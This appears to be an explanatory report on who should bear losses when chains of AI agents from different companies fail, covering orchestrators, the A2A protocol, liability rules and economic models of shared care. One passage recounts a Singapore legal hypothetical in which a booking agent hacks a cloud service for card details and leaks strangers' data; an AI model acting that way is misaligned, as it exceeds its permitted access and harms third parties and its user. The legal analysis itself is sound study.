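# Who should be blamed when a chain of AI agents fails: the last agent, the orchestrator or all of them

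## Agent chains, the three default rules and who pays

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that plans and takes actions toward a goal, such as searching the web, editing files, sending messages or moving money. In an agent chain, several agents work on one task, and the output of one becomes the input or instruction of another. Companies build chains so that specialised agents can work in parallel on jobs too large for one agent. The agents may all belong to one company, or to several companies that have had no contact with each other.

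When a chain of AI agents causes harm, the loss could fall on the company whose agent acted last, the company whose agent handed out the work, all of the companies in shares, or the victim if no claim succeeds. A company that expects to pay for failures has much more reason to build in checks than one that expects someone else to pay. Lawmakers have not settled who should pay. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a core dispute over whether companies should answer for any harm their agents cause or only for harm that follows from a failure to take reasonable precautions.

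### Pipelines and orchestrators

The simplest chain is a fixed pipeline. An engineer decides in advance that one agent will extract figures from a document, a second will analyse them and a third will write the summary. Because the company knows every link before the task starts, it can test the links together and sign a contract with any other firm that supplies one.

An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task into parts and assigns them to other agents it chooses. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a financial report. The orchestrator sends one agent to find market news and company filings, has another extract revenue and income from the filings, gives those numbers to an agent that can run code, and then writes up the results. Anthropic's Research system follows the same pattern, with a lead agent delegating to subagents.

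A designer can set the list of agents an orchestrator may choose from beforehand. Blame is harder to assign when the orchestrator picks from agents it finds during the task, some of them run by other companies. In that case, no human chose the particular combination of agents that did the work, as Anita Srinivasan wrote on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog in 2026.

Agents from different companies need a shared format for this. One is the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025 and handed to the Linux Foundation that June. Rijo (2026) describes an exchange in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*. The operator of a remote agent publishes an Agent Card, a machine-readable file that lists the agent's skills, its address and the ways to log in. The client agent fetches the card, authenticates and sends a message. The remote agent either answers at once or opens a task,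 which has a status such as working, waiting for more input, completed or failed. It returns the result as a document or a block of data. The client never sees the remote agent's reasoning, memory or tools. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now houses A2A, acknowledges that the protocol also doesn't cover what a vendor's agent calls inside its own process. A remote agent could therefore pass the work to another agent without the client's operator knowing.

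Eon, a cloud data company, has published an account of doing this in practice. Its assistant routes questions to about twenty specialist agents inside one service, and Eon put three more behind A2A. Two are Eon's own, and the third is whatever agent a customer's team has built, on a framework Eon does not run and with source code Eon will never see. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, the customer's administrator pastes in a web address and credentials, Eon's software imports the agent's card, and the next question can go to the new agent. The orchestrator relies on the card's description of the agent's skills to decide when to use it, so whoever writes the card has considerable influence over what work the agent receives.

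Most agent chains today probably sit inside one company, where nobody needs to ask which company pays. The rules below are for chains that cross companies. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports that over 150 organisations support the A2A standard and that it is in production use in supply chains and financial services. Dougherty (2026), in *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)*, recommends the protocol but writes that few people use it and that state-of-the-art multi-agent workflows still run on a single machine. Rijo, who covers the advertising trade, counts only 5 of 22 AI firms using it. Anthropic engineers also report that the company has seen teams spend months on elaborate multi-agent designs, only to find that better prompting of a single agent worked as well.

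### Four questions inside the word "blame"

Suppose company A runs an orchestrator that pays bills for its customers. For each invoice, the orchestrator has company B's agent read the supplier's bank details, and then has company C's agent make the payment. B's agent misreads a digit but reports the task as completed. The orchestrator passes the number on, C's agent pays a stranger, and the customer loses $10,000. The customer asks who is to blame. That question combines four different ones.

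Cause concerns which acts led to the loss. Lawyers usually test it by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the act. Here that test rules out none of the three, because the customer would still have the money if B's agent had read the digits correctly, A's orchestrator had stopped the number, or C's agent had not paid. Engineers doing failure attribution look more narrowly for the agent and the step that made the chain fail, and they would settle on B's agent.

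Whether B was at fault is a separate question. An operator is at fault if it took less care than the law requires, and B may have taken enough. If every invoice reader on the market gets some account numbers wrong, B's agent caused the loss even though B was not careless. A might have been careless even though its software worked as designed. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, point out that under American law a party that delegates a task can be liable for negligently selecting or supervising an agent. They think that once an AI agent starts selecting other agents, the claim is more likely to be negligent supervision.

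It is also possible that nobody was at fault. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), records a discussion of a hypothetical case among more than 20 members of the country's legal community, whom IMDA had convened. A woman tells her assistant agent to book a class that opens for booking at midnight. The cloud service holding her card details is down and she is asleep, so the agent hacks the service to get them and leaks strangers' data in the process. The group considered the possibility that every party had taken reasonable care and the hack and leak happened anyway.

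Liability means owing the victim money. Contribution is a claim by a party that paid the victim against others who share the liability. An English example shows how all four questions can have different answers. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an expert group that issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, imagined a hospital trust that uses another company's diagnostic tool. A defect in the tool harms a patient. The trust could owe the patient compensation even if it took all reasonable steps, as the law firm A&O Shearman explains, and would then have to seek contribution from the developer. The tool caused the harm, the trust may be blameless but pays, and some or all of the money may come back from the developer. The example does not apply to every chain, because it depends on a duty that the hospital cannot hand to someone else, and Bishop and Richards-Gaskin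 (2026), lawyers at the firm Shoosmiths, note that such duties are rare.

### Why the operators pay

The customer cannot recover money from an AI agent, which owns nothing, is not a legal person and, in the IMDA group's view, cannot meaningfully answer for harm. An operator, the company or person who runs an agent, pays if a court holds it liable. The IMDA paper lists others who could also be liable, including model developers, tool providers and the platforms on which firms build agents. An operator that has paid a victim may have a claim against any of these suppliers.

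Under vicarious liability, an employer answers for a wrong that an employee committed. An AI agent has no legal personality, so it cannot commit a wrong in English law. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin therefore read the UKJT's statement as generally ruling out vicarious liability for what an AI tool does. Gabison and Xian, who work from American law, think that negligence, possibly with vicarious liability, may suit autonomous agents. On the English reading, the customer cannot simply attribute the misread digit to B, and must find something that B itself did badly or a duty that B owed in person.

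The term *operator* also misleadingly suggests someone at the controls. As *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes, the responsible person is absent when the agent acts and cannot supervise each act. Because liability is assigned afterwards, a liability rule can affect safety only through what people decide in advance, such as which agents the orchestrator may call, how large a payment may go out without a human's approval, and whether anything checks the account number.

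### When contracts and evidence run out

A default rule applies when the parties have not agreed otherwise. In most commercial settings they have made some agreement, and Bishop and Richards-Gaskin expect contracts to matter more than any other part of the law in deciding who pays for AI failures. But a contract ordinarily binds only the parties to it, a doctrine known as privity. The customer in the invoice example has a contract with A and probably none with B or C. B and C may have none with each other, and if A's orchestrator found them through their cards, A's contracts with them may be little more than their standard terms.

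The protocols do not fill this gap. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, notes that A2A has no built-in way for two agents to negotiate scope, cost and liability before a task begins. A client also accepts a task once it is marked completed, without further verification, which is how the misread digit got through. Contracts, where they exist, are not always a fair solution. The IMDA group worried that the stronger party would disclaim all the liability it could, and that each company would pass the loss down the chain until it reached the end user.

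Assigning blame also depends on evidence. The IMDA paper separates a problem of principle, where the facts are clear but it is not clear who is to blame or in what proportion, from a practical one, where nobody can establish the facts at an acceptable cost or trade secrets stand in the way. Srinivasan thinks the practical problem is the main one for chains, because most exchanges between agents leave no log. Eon ran into a version of it when A2A did not carry enough information about where an answer came from for a second person to check it, and Eon's engineers had to write their own extension.

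If the customer cannot show whether B's agent misread the digit or A's orchestrator garbled it afterwards, a rule that requires proof of carelessness may leave the customer with the loss. A rule based on role requires proof only of who ran which part of the chain. Some of the Singapore lawyers doubted that AI needs special treatment here, since courts have dealt with missing evidence before and could adapt case by case. Others thought AI made proof exceptionally difficult. A California statute, AB 316, stops a defendant from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but, as Srinivasan points out, it does not specify which of three companies should pay.

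### The three rules

Under the **last-actor rule**, the operator of the agent that acted last before the harm bears the loss. In the invoice chain, that is C, which sent the money.

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) comes closest to a theoretical case for this rule. It starts from Promise Theory, a framework for describing independent agents, in which no agent can make a promise on behalf of another. From this Burgess derives the Downstream Principle. Because a receiver can refuse whatever a provider offers, the agent farthest down the chain has the final choice, and attempts to push responsibility back upstream are bound to fail. On this view, C's agent could have declined to pay. But A's orchestrator was also a receiver when it accepted the bank details from B's agent, and Burgess himself gives ultimate responsibility to the agent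 that coordinates the service and to its owner. He also expects complicated incidents to end in a compromise among several parties. The principle therefore points to C less clearly than its name suggests, and the freedom to refuse does little to help an operator that cannot tell whether an account number is wrong.

Under the **orchestrator rule**, A bears the loss because it operates the orchestrator. One argument for this rule is that a user cannot reasonably audit the agents that other agents bring in. For this reason, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks" in *Intelligent AI Delegation*: at set points in a long chain, an agent must either accept full liability for everything downstream of it or stop and ask a human for new authority. If A's orchestrator accepted that liability, A would have adopted the orchestrator rule by contract. Srinivasan lists a softer version among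 the options for legislators, in which the developer of the orchestrating agent is presumed primarily responsible but can rebut that presumption with evidence.

The **sharing rule** divides the loss among the operators, either by fixed fractions or by degree of fault. Of the three rules, it most directly addresses the concern in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) that when agents trigger one another's behaviour, responsibility spreads in ways that "resist clean attribution". Only fixed fractions avoid the need for attribution, though, because dividing the loss by fault still requires someone to decide how much each operator was at fault.

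The last-actor rule, the orchestrator rule and sharing by fixed fractions are all positional rules, which assign blame by a party's place or role in the chain, regardless of who was careless. Neither the last-actor rule nor the orchestrator rule makes B pay, even though B's agent made the mistake.

A purely positional rule imposes strict liability, meaning a party is liable for harm whether or not it was careless. C would pay for every misdirected payment, however good its systems. Negligence requires the claimant to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, took less care than the law requires and thereby caused a loss that was not too remote. A legislature could combine negligence with a positional rule, for instance by making C the first party liable unless it had run the checks that a reasonable payment company runs. If C had run them, the customer would bear the loss unless somebody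 else was careless.

For now, negligence is the usual starting point where no contract applies. Most of the Singapore lawyers thought existing law, including contract and negligence, could handle many cases, and SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports a similar conclusion for England and Wales. The Singapore group split over strict liability, which would spare victims a technical dispute over which component failed. Some objected that it would treat a company that invested in testing and guardrails the same as one that did not.

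Under joint and several liability, the victim may collect the whole loss from any one liable operator, which may then claim shares from the others. The customer could collect all $10,000 from A, leaving A to seek B's and C's shares. Without this rule, each operator owes only its own share, so if B has gone bankrupt, the customer loses B's part.

So the rule that decides whom the victim can claim from can differ from the rule that divides the loss among the operators. The IMDA paper describes two ways to arrange this. In one, the victim may sue any member of a defined group, and the members then divide the loss according to how much control each had. In the other, the law names one party to compensate the victim first, perhaps because it has the money or is closest to the victim, and that party then recovers from the others. In the invoice chain, A might owe the customer everything under an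 orchestrator rule and then recover the whole sum from B because B was careless, which would leave B bearing the loss.

That holds only if the second claim succeeds. If the logs are missing, B has no money, or the lawyers would cost more than $10,000, A bears the loss, and the rule for the victim's claim alone decides who pays. An operator deciding how much to spend on checks has to guess which of these will happen.

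### The invoice example in figures

B's agent misreads the bank details in 2% of tasks. Each wrong payment loses $10,000, and the money does not come back. The expected loss is therefore 0.02 × $10,000, or $200 a task. Any of the three operators can add a check, at a different price:

| Operator | What its agent does | Cost of a check, per task |
|---|---|---|
| A | Orchestrates: assigns the reading and the payment | $40 |
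| B | Reads the supplier's bank details from the invoice | $20 |
| C | Makes the payment | $60 |

An operator that checks pays for the check on every task, including the 98% where nothing is wrong. Each check catches three-quarters of the errors that reach it. If B alone checks, wrong details survive in 0.5% of tasks, and a further check by A or C could catch only those. B's check is the cheapest because B already has the invoice open and can read it again. A would have to fetch the invoice and compare it with B's answer. C receives only an account number and an amount, so it would have to find out from another source whose account it is.

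## Economic theory of several parties who could each prevent the harm

Much of the economics of law would start with the prices of the three checks in the invoice chain to determine who should pay for a failure. This approach goes back to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who thought accident law should aim to reduce costs. *The Legal Duty to Incorporate Mistakes of the Victim* (Visscher, 2008) lists the costs he had in mind. The main one is accident losses plus the money people spend avoiding accidents. The others are the hardship when a loss falls on someone badly placed to bear it, and the expense of running the legal system.

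If either of two parties could have prevented an accident, it costs least for the party with the cheaper precaution to take it and the other to do nothing. Economists call that party the cheapest avoider, or least-cost avoider. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, points out that this assumes each party's precaution is enough to prevent the accident by itself. The checks in the invoice chain don't meet that condition, because each one misses a quarter of the errors, so a second check might be worth paying for.

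| Who checks | Cost of checks | Expected loss that remains | Total cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $200 | $200 |
| B | $20 | $50 | $70 |
| A | $40 | $50 | $90 |
| C | $60 | $50 | $110 |
| A and B | $60 | $12.50 | $72.50 |
| A, B and C | $120 | $3.13 | $123.13 |

It is best for B alone to check, but only by a small margin. Once B has checked, A's check would cost $40 and save $37.50. If each check caught 70% of errors instead of 75%, A's check would save $42, and it would be best for both to check. Looking for a single cheapest avoider gives the right answer here because the checks are fairly good and fairly expensive.

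### One operator bears the whole loss

In this example, liability is strict, the customer always recovers the full $10,000 at no legal cost, and every operator knows the figures and chooses whatever costs it least on average.

Under the last-actor rule, C expects to pay $200 a task if it doesn't check. If it does, it expects to pay $60 for the check and $50 in remaining losses, or $110 in all, so it checks. A and B bear none of the losses whether or not they check, so neither does. The total expected cost is $110 a task, which is $90 less than if no one checked but $40 more than in the best outcome.

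Under the orchestrator rule, A also checks, because a $40 check plus the remaining $50 loss comes to $90, compared with a $200 loss without a check. Since A gives B its work, it could instead pay B to check. Any price between B's $20 cost of checking and A's $40 cost benefits both. At $30, A's total cost falls from $90 to $80 and B makes a $10 profit. The $30 only moves money between the companies, so their combined cost is the $20 check plus the $50 loss, or $70.

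The economist Ronald Coase described this kind of bargain in 1960. If parties can negotiate cheaply, they can correct a rule that puts the loss in the wrong place. Visscher notes that accident law mostly deals with situations where negotiation costs too much. C is in that situation, since it would gain from paying B to check but may never have dealt with B. The orchestrator rule has an advantage here even if A's own check is no cheaper than C's.

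The bargain also requires A to verify that B checks. If A can't, B can take the $30, skip the check and save $20, and A's expected cost rises to $230. A could instead move the liability to B through a contract that makes B cover every wrong payment. B would then check without supervision, because its expected cost would be $70 with the check and $200 without it, but it would charge A at least $70 a task.

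### The second party responds to the first

Agents in a chain act one after another, and an operator further down may be able to see what happened before its turn. Shavell (1983), in *Torts in Which Victim and Injurer Act Sequentially*, studied accidents in which the second party responds to what the first did, and the first foresees that response when deciding how careful to be. Shavell's main result is that both parties take the right care under any liability rule that leads the second to act optimally if and only if the first did.

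Figures Visscher uses for a two-party accident illustrate the condition. Taking care costs the victim 2 and the injurer 3, and an accident costs the victim 100. The chance of an accident is 15% if neither takes care, 12% if only the victim does, 10% if only the injurer does and 6% if both do. The cost of care plus the expected loss in these four cases is 15, 14, 13 and 11, so both should take care.

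In this example, the victim acts first, and the injurer pays only if it was careless and the victim was careful. If the victim is careful, the injurer spends 3 on care to avoid expected damages of 12. If the victim is careless, the injurer owes nothing either way, so it takes no care. The victim can predict this. Care would cost the victim 2 plus an expected loss of 6, while carelessness would mean an expected loss of 15, so the victim takes care, and the injurer does too.

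This works because the first party suffers if it is careless. In the invoice chain, B acts first, and under the last-actor rule it pays nothing whatever C does. C's check protects the customer but gives B no reason to make its own. To meet Shavell's condition, a rule would have to make B bear the loss whenever B skipped a check it should have made.

Under such a rule, if the first party is careless anyway, the second may have no reason to prevent an accident that it could easily stop. In Visscher's example, a driver opening a car door can look in the mirror more easily than all other traffic can keep well away from parked cars. Once the door is open, though, an approaching driver who can still brake becomes the cheapest avoider. The doctrine of last clear chance, which courts developed for such cases, places the loss on the party that had the final opportunity to avoid it.

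*Sharing Responsibility Instead of Allocating Blame* (Friedman 2018) gives an example of how this affects the first party. A driver sees how carefully a pedestrian approaches a crossing, then decides whether to slow down. Slowing down costs the average driver $50, and an accident costs the pedestrian $2,000.

If the pedestrian is careful and the driver keeps going, the chance of an accident is 4%, for an expected loss of $80. Slowing down would cost the driver $50 and save only $40, so the law doesn't require it. If the pedestrian is only moderately careful, the expected loss is $120 when the driver keeps going and $60 when the driver slows down. Slowing down now saves $60, so a driver who doesn't slow down is liable. Being less careful therefore reduces the pedestrian's expected loss from $80 to $60, a gain of $20, while the driver spends $50 to make up for it.

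In 1981 the economist Donald Wittman proposed a way to preserve the second party's incentive to take care without weakening the first party's. Under marginal cost liability, as Visscher describes it, a careless first party pays for the extra care the second must take because of its mistake, and bears any loss that still occurs. If the second party fails to take that extra care, it bears the loss instead. If B skips its check and only C can still act, B would owe C $60 for a check and bear the remaining $50 loss, for a total of $110. Checking the invoice would have cost B only $20, or $70 if B also had to bear the remaining loss. B would therefore check, and if it didn't, C would still have a reason to do so.

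Both Friedman and Visscher doubt that the rule is workable. Friedman calls such solutions theoretically elegant but impractical for everyday interactions, because money would have to change hands whenever one party slowed down for another. Visscher adds that a tort claim requires a loss, but the extra care costs money even when nothing goes wrong. Wittman's answer was fines, such as those for speeding, which charge for the carelessness itself. Companies that already bill each other for every task could make small payments more easily than motorists can. But C would have to know that B had skipped its check, and a task status of "completed" doesn't show this.

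Applying Shavell's result to AI agents raises another difficulty. Shavell found that the result may not hold in an extension of the basic model, and Friedman notes that the 1983 article also covers care that varies by chance. B can choose to buy a check but can't ensure that it will catch a particular error. When B is careful and its agent still makes mistakes, removing C's incentive to catch them increases losses without making B more careful.

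### How sharing dilutes care

If the three operators share the loss equally, each expects to pay $66.67 a task when nobody checks. B could reduce its cost to $36.67 by checking, which is $20 plus a third of the remaining $50. A would also gain by checking, because its cost would fall to $56.67 ($40 + $16.67), but C's cost would rise to $76.67.

Once one operator is checking, a second check would reduce the expected loss by $37.50, but the operator that paid for it would keep only a third of that saving, or $12.50. Even B's check costs more than that. If each operator either always checks or never does, there are therefore two equilibria, in which no operator can do better by changing only its own choice. In one, only B checks and the total cost is $70. In the other, only A checks and the total is $90. B would prefer the second, where it pays $16.67 instead of $36.67, and it won't check if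 it is convinced that A will. There is also a third equilibrium, in which A and B fail to coordinate and each check some tasks at random, with an average total of about $101.

Adding operators to the group weakens each one's incentive to check, because the first check saves $150 in expected losses but the operator that pays for it keeps only $150/*n* when *n* operators share the losses equally. Suppose the added operators cannot check the account number themselves. With four operators, A's share of the saving is $37.50, less than the $40 its check costs, so A stops checking. This happens to help, because only B is now willing to check and the $90 outcome can no longer occur. B keeps checking with up to seven operators. With eight, its share is $18.75, less than the $20 its check costs, so it stops too. The total then rises to $200, even though a $20 check would still save $150.

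Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that the problem is general. If team members can observe their joint output but not each other's effort, no way of dividing the output will lead them all to work the efficient amount. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the proof, and its main idea can be shown in dollars. At the efficient level, the last bit of effort costs a member as much as it adds to output, so if a member slacks off slightly and saves $1, output also falls by about $1. To deter this, the member's pay must fall by at least $1. But nobody knows who slacked off, so everyone's pay has to fall by $1, which adds up to $3 in a team of three. Output has fallen by only about $1, and a rule that pays out exactly what the team produces can't cut total pay by $3.

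Let *x* be the output and *s<sub>i</sub>(x)* the pay of member *i*. Efficient effort requires every member's pay to rise one for one with output, so each slope *s<sub>i</sub>′(x)* must be 1. But if the payments always add up to *x*, the slopes must add up to 1, and both conditions cannot hold with more than one member. Border notes that this short proof works only for smooth sharing rules, and gives a longer one for rules with sudden jumps.

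Dividing a loss among operators is the same problem with the sign reversed. However, Holmstrom's result depends on people being able to vary their effort by small amounts. The check in the invoice chain is all or nothing, so equal thirds can still lead to the best outcome there, at least when there are only a few operators.

Holmstrom proposed dropping the requirement that the payments balance. An outsider can promise each member a bonus if the team reaches its target and nothing if it doesn't, and keep whatever is left over. The equivalent for liability would be to charge each of the three operators the full $10,000. If only A were checking, B would add its own $20 check because it would save B $37.50. A would then stop, because its $40 check would save it only $37.50. The only equilibrium without random checking is the best one, with B checking alone. But the operators would pay $30,000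 for a $10,000 loss, and courts don't ordinarily award more than the harm to solve an incentive problem.

### How negligence can restore care

Holmstrom's result applies when nobody can observe what each member did. Friedman notes that a fault-based rule avoids it because a court examines each party's conduct separately. *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors* (Landes and Posner, 1980) helped lay the foundations for analysing several injurers in this way. *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1989) compared the methods courts use to divide damages and concluded that several are inefficient.

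*Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1998), a later survey by the same two scholars, explains the reasoning with a landfill. Two firms dump waste at one site, and each extra unit of waste does more damage than the one before. A court sets each firm's limit at the level that is best for society. Under negligence with joint and several liability, a firm that exceeds its limit while the other complies must pay for the whole increase in damage. At the limit the court has chosen, that increase is greater than the firm's profit from the extra dumping, so the firm complies. Both firms exceeding their limits can't be an equilibrium either, because together they would pay more than they gained from the extra dumping, and at least one would do better by complying.

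If each firm owes only its own share, a firm that exceeds its limit pays for only part of the extra damage, so it has too little reason to stop. The victim can't recover the rest because the other firm did nothing wrong.

Strict liability in proportion to waste also leads to too much dumping. Suppose the damage equals the square of the total waste. If each firm dumps one unit, the damage is 4 and each pays 2. If one of them dumps a second unit, the damage rises to 9. That firm has dumped two-thirds of the waste, so it pays 6. It pays only 4 more than before, although it has caused 5 more in damage, and the other firm pays the remaining 1.

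In the invoice chain, a court that knew all the figures would require only B to check. If B skipped the check, it would be the only negligent party and would expect to pay $200 a task, so it would spend the $20 instead. The total would be $70, and adding a fourth or an eighth operator wouldn't change it, because B wouldn't share the liability with anyone. The customer would bear the remaining $50, since nobody had been careless.

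A court needs a great deal of information to apply a negligence rule. Shavell's survey explains that under strict liability the court has to observe only the harm, while under negligence it must also work out the best level of care and find out how much care the defendant took. For an agent chain run by three companies, the court would have to compare the prices and success rates of the checks each company could run, then establish which ones each company did run.

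Mistakes by the court can lead parties to take too much care or too little. Friedman imagines a road where due care means driving at 65 miles per hour and courts can measure speed only to within five. Slowing to 60 costs the driver $25 in time and reduces expected accident losses by $20, so it isn't worthwhile. But a driver doing 65 may be measured as speeding and expects to pay $50 in damages, while a driver doing 60 is safe from liability, so the driver slows down. If instead the court's findings had no connection with the care a party took, being careful would not reduce that party's chance of being liable, and each party would in effect bear a fixed fraction of the loss. A rule that divides losses by fault could therefore turn into a rule of fixed fractions in an agent chain with no usable logs, which would again dilute each party's incentive to take care.

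### When shared liability leads to too much care

Economists writing about several injurers have mostly worried about too little care. In *Shared Liability and Excessive Care*, Guttel, Procaccia and Winter argue that shared liability can also lead to too much care, depending on how the parties' precautions interact.

In one example, two factories sit beside a lake. Each can install a filter for 6, and contamination would cost 10. In the first version, the lake becomes contaminated only if both factories pollute it, so one filter is enough and the filters are substitutes. Spending 6 to avoid a loss of 10 is worthwhile, but each factory expects to pay only 5 if the harm occurs, so neither installs a filter. This is the usual dilution problem, and the invoice chain resembles it because a second check is worth much less than the first.

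In the second version, pollution from either factory is enough to contaminate the lake. The filters are now complements, since each is useless without the other. Preventing the harm would cost 12, so it would be better to accept the loss of 10. If neither factory expects the other to install a filter, neither will, because each one's half of the loss is 5 and a filter costs 6. But if one factory does install a filter, the other becomes the only polluter and is liable for the full 10, so it will pay 6 for its own filter. Both factories installing filters is therefore also an equilibrium, even though it wastes money. If the filters cost 4 and 8, it becomes the only equilibrium under strict liability. The first factory would rather pay 4 than 5 or 10, whatever the second does, and the second would then rather pay 8 than 10.

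A negligence rule doesn't remove the problem. Courts usually ask whether a defendant failed to take a precaution that was worth its cost. Once one factory has a filter, a second filter costing 6 would prevent a loss of 10, so the factory without one looks careless. Changing how the factories share liability doesn't help either, because a factory that installs a filter isn't liable at all, which leaves nothing to share.

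An agent chain could have this structure if a thief could reach a customer's files through any one weak agent. Securing A's agent would then help little unless B and C secured theirs. If an operator expected the others to invest heavily in security, it would know that any theft would come through its own agent, and it might spend as much as they did even if the total cost exceeded the likely losses. The effect of a sharing rule therefore depends on the kind of failure as well as the number of operators.

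Guttel and colleagues propose a rule that would address both problems. If any injurers were negligent, only they would share the loss. If none were, everyone who caused the harm would share the loss. An injurer could also defend itself by showing that its precaution had become worthwhile only because others took excessive care. In the invoice chain, B would pay the whole loss if it had skipped its check. If it had checked and an error got through anyway, all three operators would share the loss. B would check, the total would be $70 and the customer would receive full compensation, which ordinary negligence doesn't achieve. The court would still need enough information to decide who was negligent.

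Li and Schnedler (2024), in *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame*, find a different reason why making everyone responsible can fail. In their model, a manager sees only whether a project succeeded and won't punish anyone who might not really have been responsible. The project needs work from at least two people, and any team member could take charge and ask the others to help. If the whole team is formally responsible and the project fails, the manager can't tell who should have taken charge, so he or she blames nobody. Because the members expect this, they do nothing.

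In the model, naming one person as responsible solves the problem only if the manager can't blame anyone else. Otherwise, the same uncertainty returns. This gives some support to an orchestrator rule that protects B and C from claims, since A can ask B for help and pay for it. The support is limited because the result comes from the manager's reluctance to punish the wrong person, whereas a court applying strict liability would order payment without considering who deserved blame.

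### When an operator cannot pay

The calculations above assume that the liable operator can pay for the whole loss. Suppose C owns only $2,500. Under the last-actor rule, a wrong payment can cost C no more than that, so without a check it expects to pay 2% of $2,500, or $50 a task. With a check, it would expect to pay $60 plus 0.5% of $2,500, or $72.50, so C doesn't check.

The total cost is then $200, the same as if nobody were liable. When a payment goes wrong, the customer recovers $2,500 and loses the other $7,500. On average, the customer bears $150 of the $200 expected loss per task.

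A check reduces the chance of a wrong payment by 1.5 percentage points, so it is worth $60 to C only if C has more than $4,000 to lose. The threshold is about $2,667 for A and $1,333 for B. With the same $2,500, B would check if it were liable, but A and C would not. These figures ignore the value of staying in business. If bankruptcy would cost C years of future profits, it has more to lose than the money it holds today.

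Under joint and several liability, the other operators would have to cover C's shortfall, which can also affect how careful they are. Kornhauser and Revesz consider the landfill case in which one firm has no assets. That firm dumps as much as it likes, and the other faces the entire bill. If the second firm is rich enough, it cuts its own dumping to compensate. If it has only moderate assets, it may be unable to pay even if it is careful, so it might as well dump freely and go bankrupt too. Kornhauser and Revesz call this a "domino" effect. If the second firm owed only its own share, it might still have assets to protect by being careful, so neither rule is better at every level of wealth.

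This can't happen in the invoice chain, because a check changes how often a loss occurs, not how large it is. If liability were joint and several and split into equal thirds, A and B would each pay $3,750 for a wrong payment instead of $3,333, which would give them slightly more reason to check. The landfill is more like a chain in which the operators' care determines how many payments a fault spoils.

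## Economic models of blame along a whole chain

A failure in the invoice chain causes a single loss at the end, but other failures cause a loss at every step they pass through. If a supplier delivers late, a manufacturer may have to break its promise to a retailer, which then has nothing to sell. The manufacturer has both suffered a loss and caused one. Economists have modelled such cascades, mainly in supply chains, and have worked out how much each firm should pay depending on where the failure began.

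A chain of three firms is enough to compare the rules. If firm 1 fails to deliver, firm 2 loses $10. If firm 2 fails, firm 3 loses $20, and if firm 3 fails, the customer loses $100. Each firm needs the previous firm's delivery to make its own, so a failure by firm 1 causes all three losses, or $130 in total.

### Fixed fractions of each loss

Gudmundsson, Hougaard and Ko (2024), in *Sharing Sequentially Triggered Losses*, asked whether the firm that starts a cascade should pay only for the harm it causes directly or also for losses further down. Their fixed-fraction rules are a compromise in which the first firm pays in full for the loss it directly causes and shares the cost of each later loss with the firm that directly caused it. The later firm pays a fraction λ and the first firm pays the rest. If *L<sub>i</sub>* is the loss that firm *i* directly causes, firm 1 pays *L*<sub>1</sub> +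 (1 − λ)(*L*<sub>2</sub> + … + *L<sub>n</sub>*) and every other firm pays λ*L<sub>i</sub>*.

With λ = 1, each firm pays for its own link, so the three pay $10, $20 and $100. With λ = 0, firm 1 pays the whole $130. With λ = ½, they pay $70, $10 and $50.

*Position values and fixed-fraction rules for rooted tree cost allocation problems* (van den Brink, Gavilán and colleagues, 2026) shows that only the fixed-fraction rules meet six conditions. Payments must add up to the total loss, and nobody may profit from a failure. Dividing two sets of losses separately must give the same result as dividing them together. Adding a firm that causes no loss to the end of the chain must not change what the others pay. If more firms share a loss, no existing firm's part of it may rise. Two neighbouring firms must not be able to save money by merging.

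Under these rules, firm 2 pays nothing towards the $100 loss, even though its own failure to deliver led to firm 3's. Van den Brink and colleagues think this is a drawback and add a second parameter, β, for the firms in the middle. When a loss arises at the third step, the middle firm pays a fraction β of it. The firm that directly caused the loss pays a fraction α of what remains, and the first firm pays the rest. In longer chains, each additional firm shrinks all the existing shares by the same proportion. For a loss at step *j*, where *j* is at least 3, the shares are:

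- first firm: (1 − α)(1 − β) / (1 + (*j* − 3)β)
- each firm in the middle: β / (1 + (*j* − 3)β)
- firm that directly caused the loss: α(1 − β) / (1 + (*j* − 3)β)

Setting β to zero gives the fixed-fraction rules. Setting α to ½ and β to ⅓ divides each loss equally between the firm that directly caused it and every firm before it in the chain. Ni and Wang proposed this rule, called upstream equal sharing, in 2007 for countries sharing the cost of cleaning a polluted river. In the example, firm 1 pays all of the $10 loss, half of the $20 loss and a third of the $100 loss, for a total of $53.30. Firm 2 pays $43.30 and firm 3 pays $33.30.

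Both papers recommend their rules for smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically. An agent chain might settle small losses this way when a court case would cost more than the loss. But an operator can create new agents almost for free, so it might try to cut its bill by inserting fake ones. Under a fixed-fraction rule, a fake agent that causes no loss leaves every existing payment unchanged. Under upstream equal sharing, the operator ends up paying more. If firm 2 adds a fake firm behind itself, four firms share the $100 loss, and firm 2 and its fake pay $50 of it instead of $33.30.

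Equal sharing has the opposite weakness, because it fails the condition about merging. If firms 2 and 3 present themselves as a single firm that directly causes $120 of losses, they pay $60 in total instead of the $76.70 they would pay as separate firms. An operator whose remote agent calls other agents that the client cannot see would therefore save money by not disclosing them.

### Charging the first firm to fail

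The fixed-fraction model starts after the loss has happened. *Managing cascading disruptions through optimal liability assignment* (Gudmundsson, Hougaard and Sethuraman, 2024) examines how the division of losses affects what firms spend on avoiding them.

In the model, every firm decides how much to spend on preparation before anyone knows whether something will go wrong. More spending makes a firm more likely to succeed, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before, and a firm that spends nothing is certain to fail. No firm can see what another has spent, but they all know the possible losses and how much reliability a given amount of spending buys. The firms then act in order, and once one fails, so does every firm after it.

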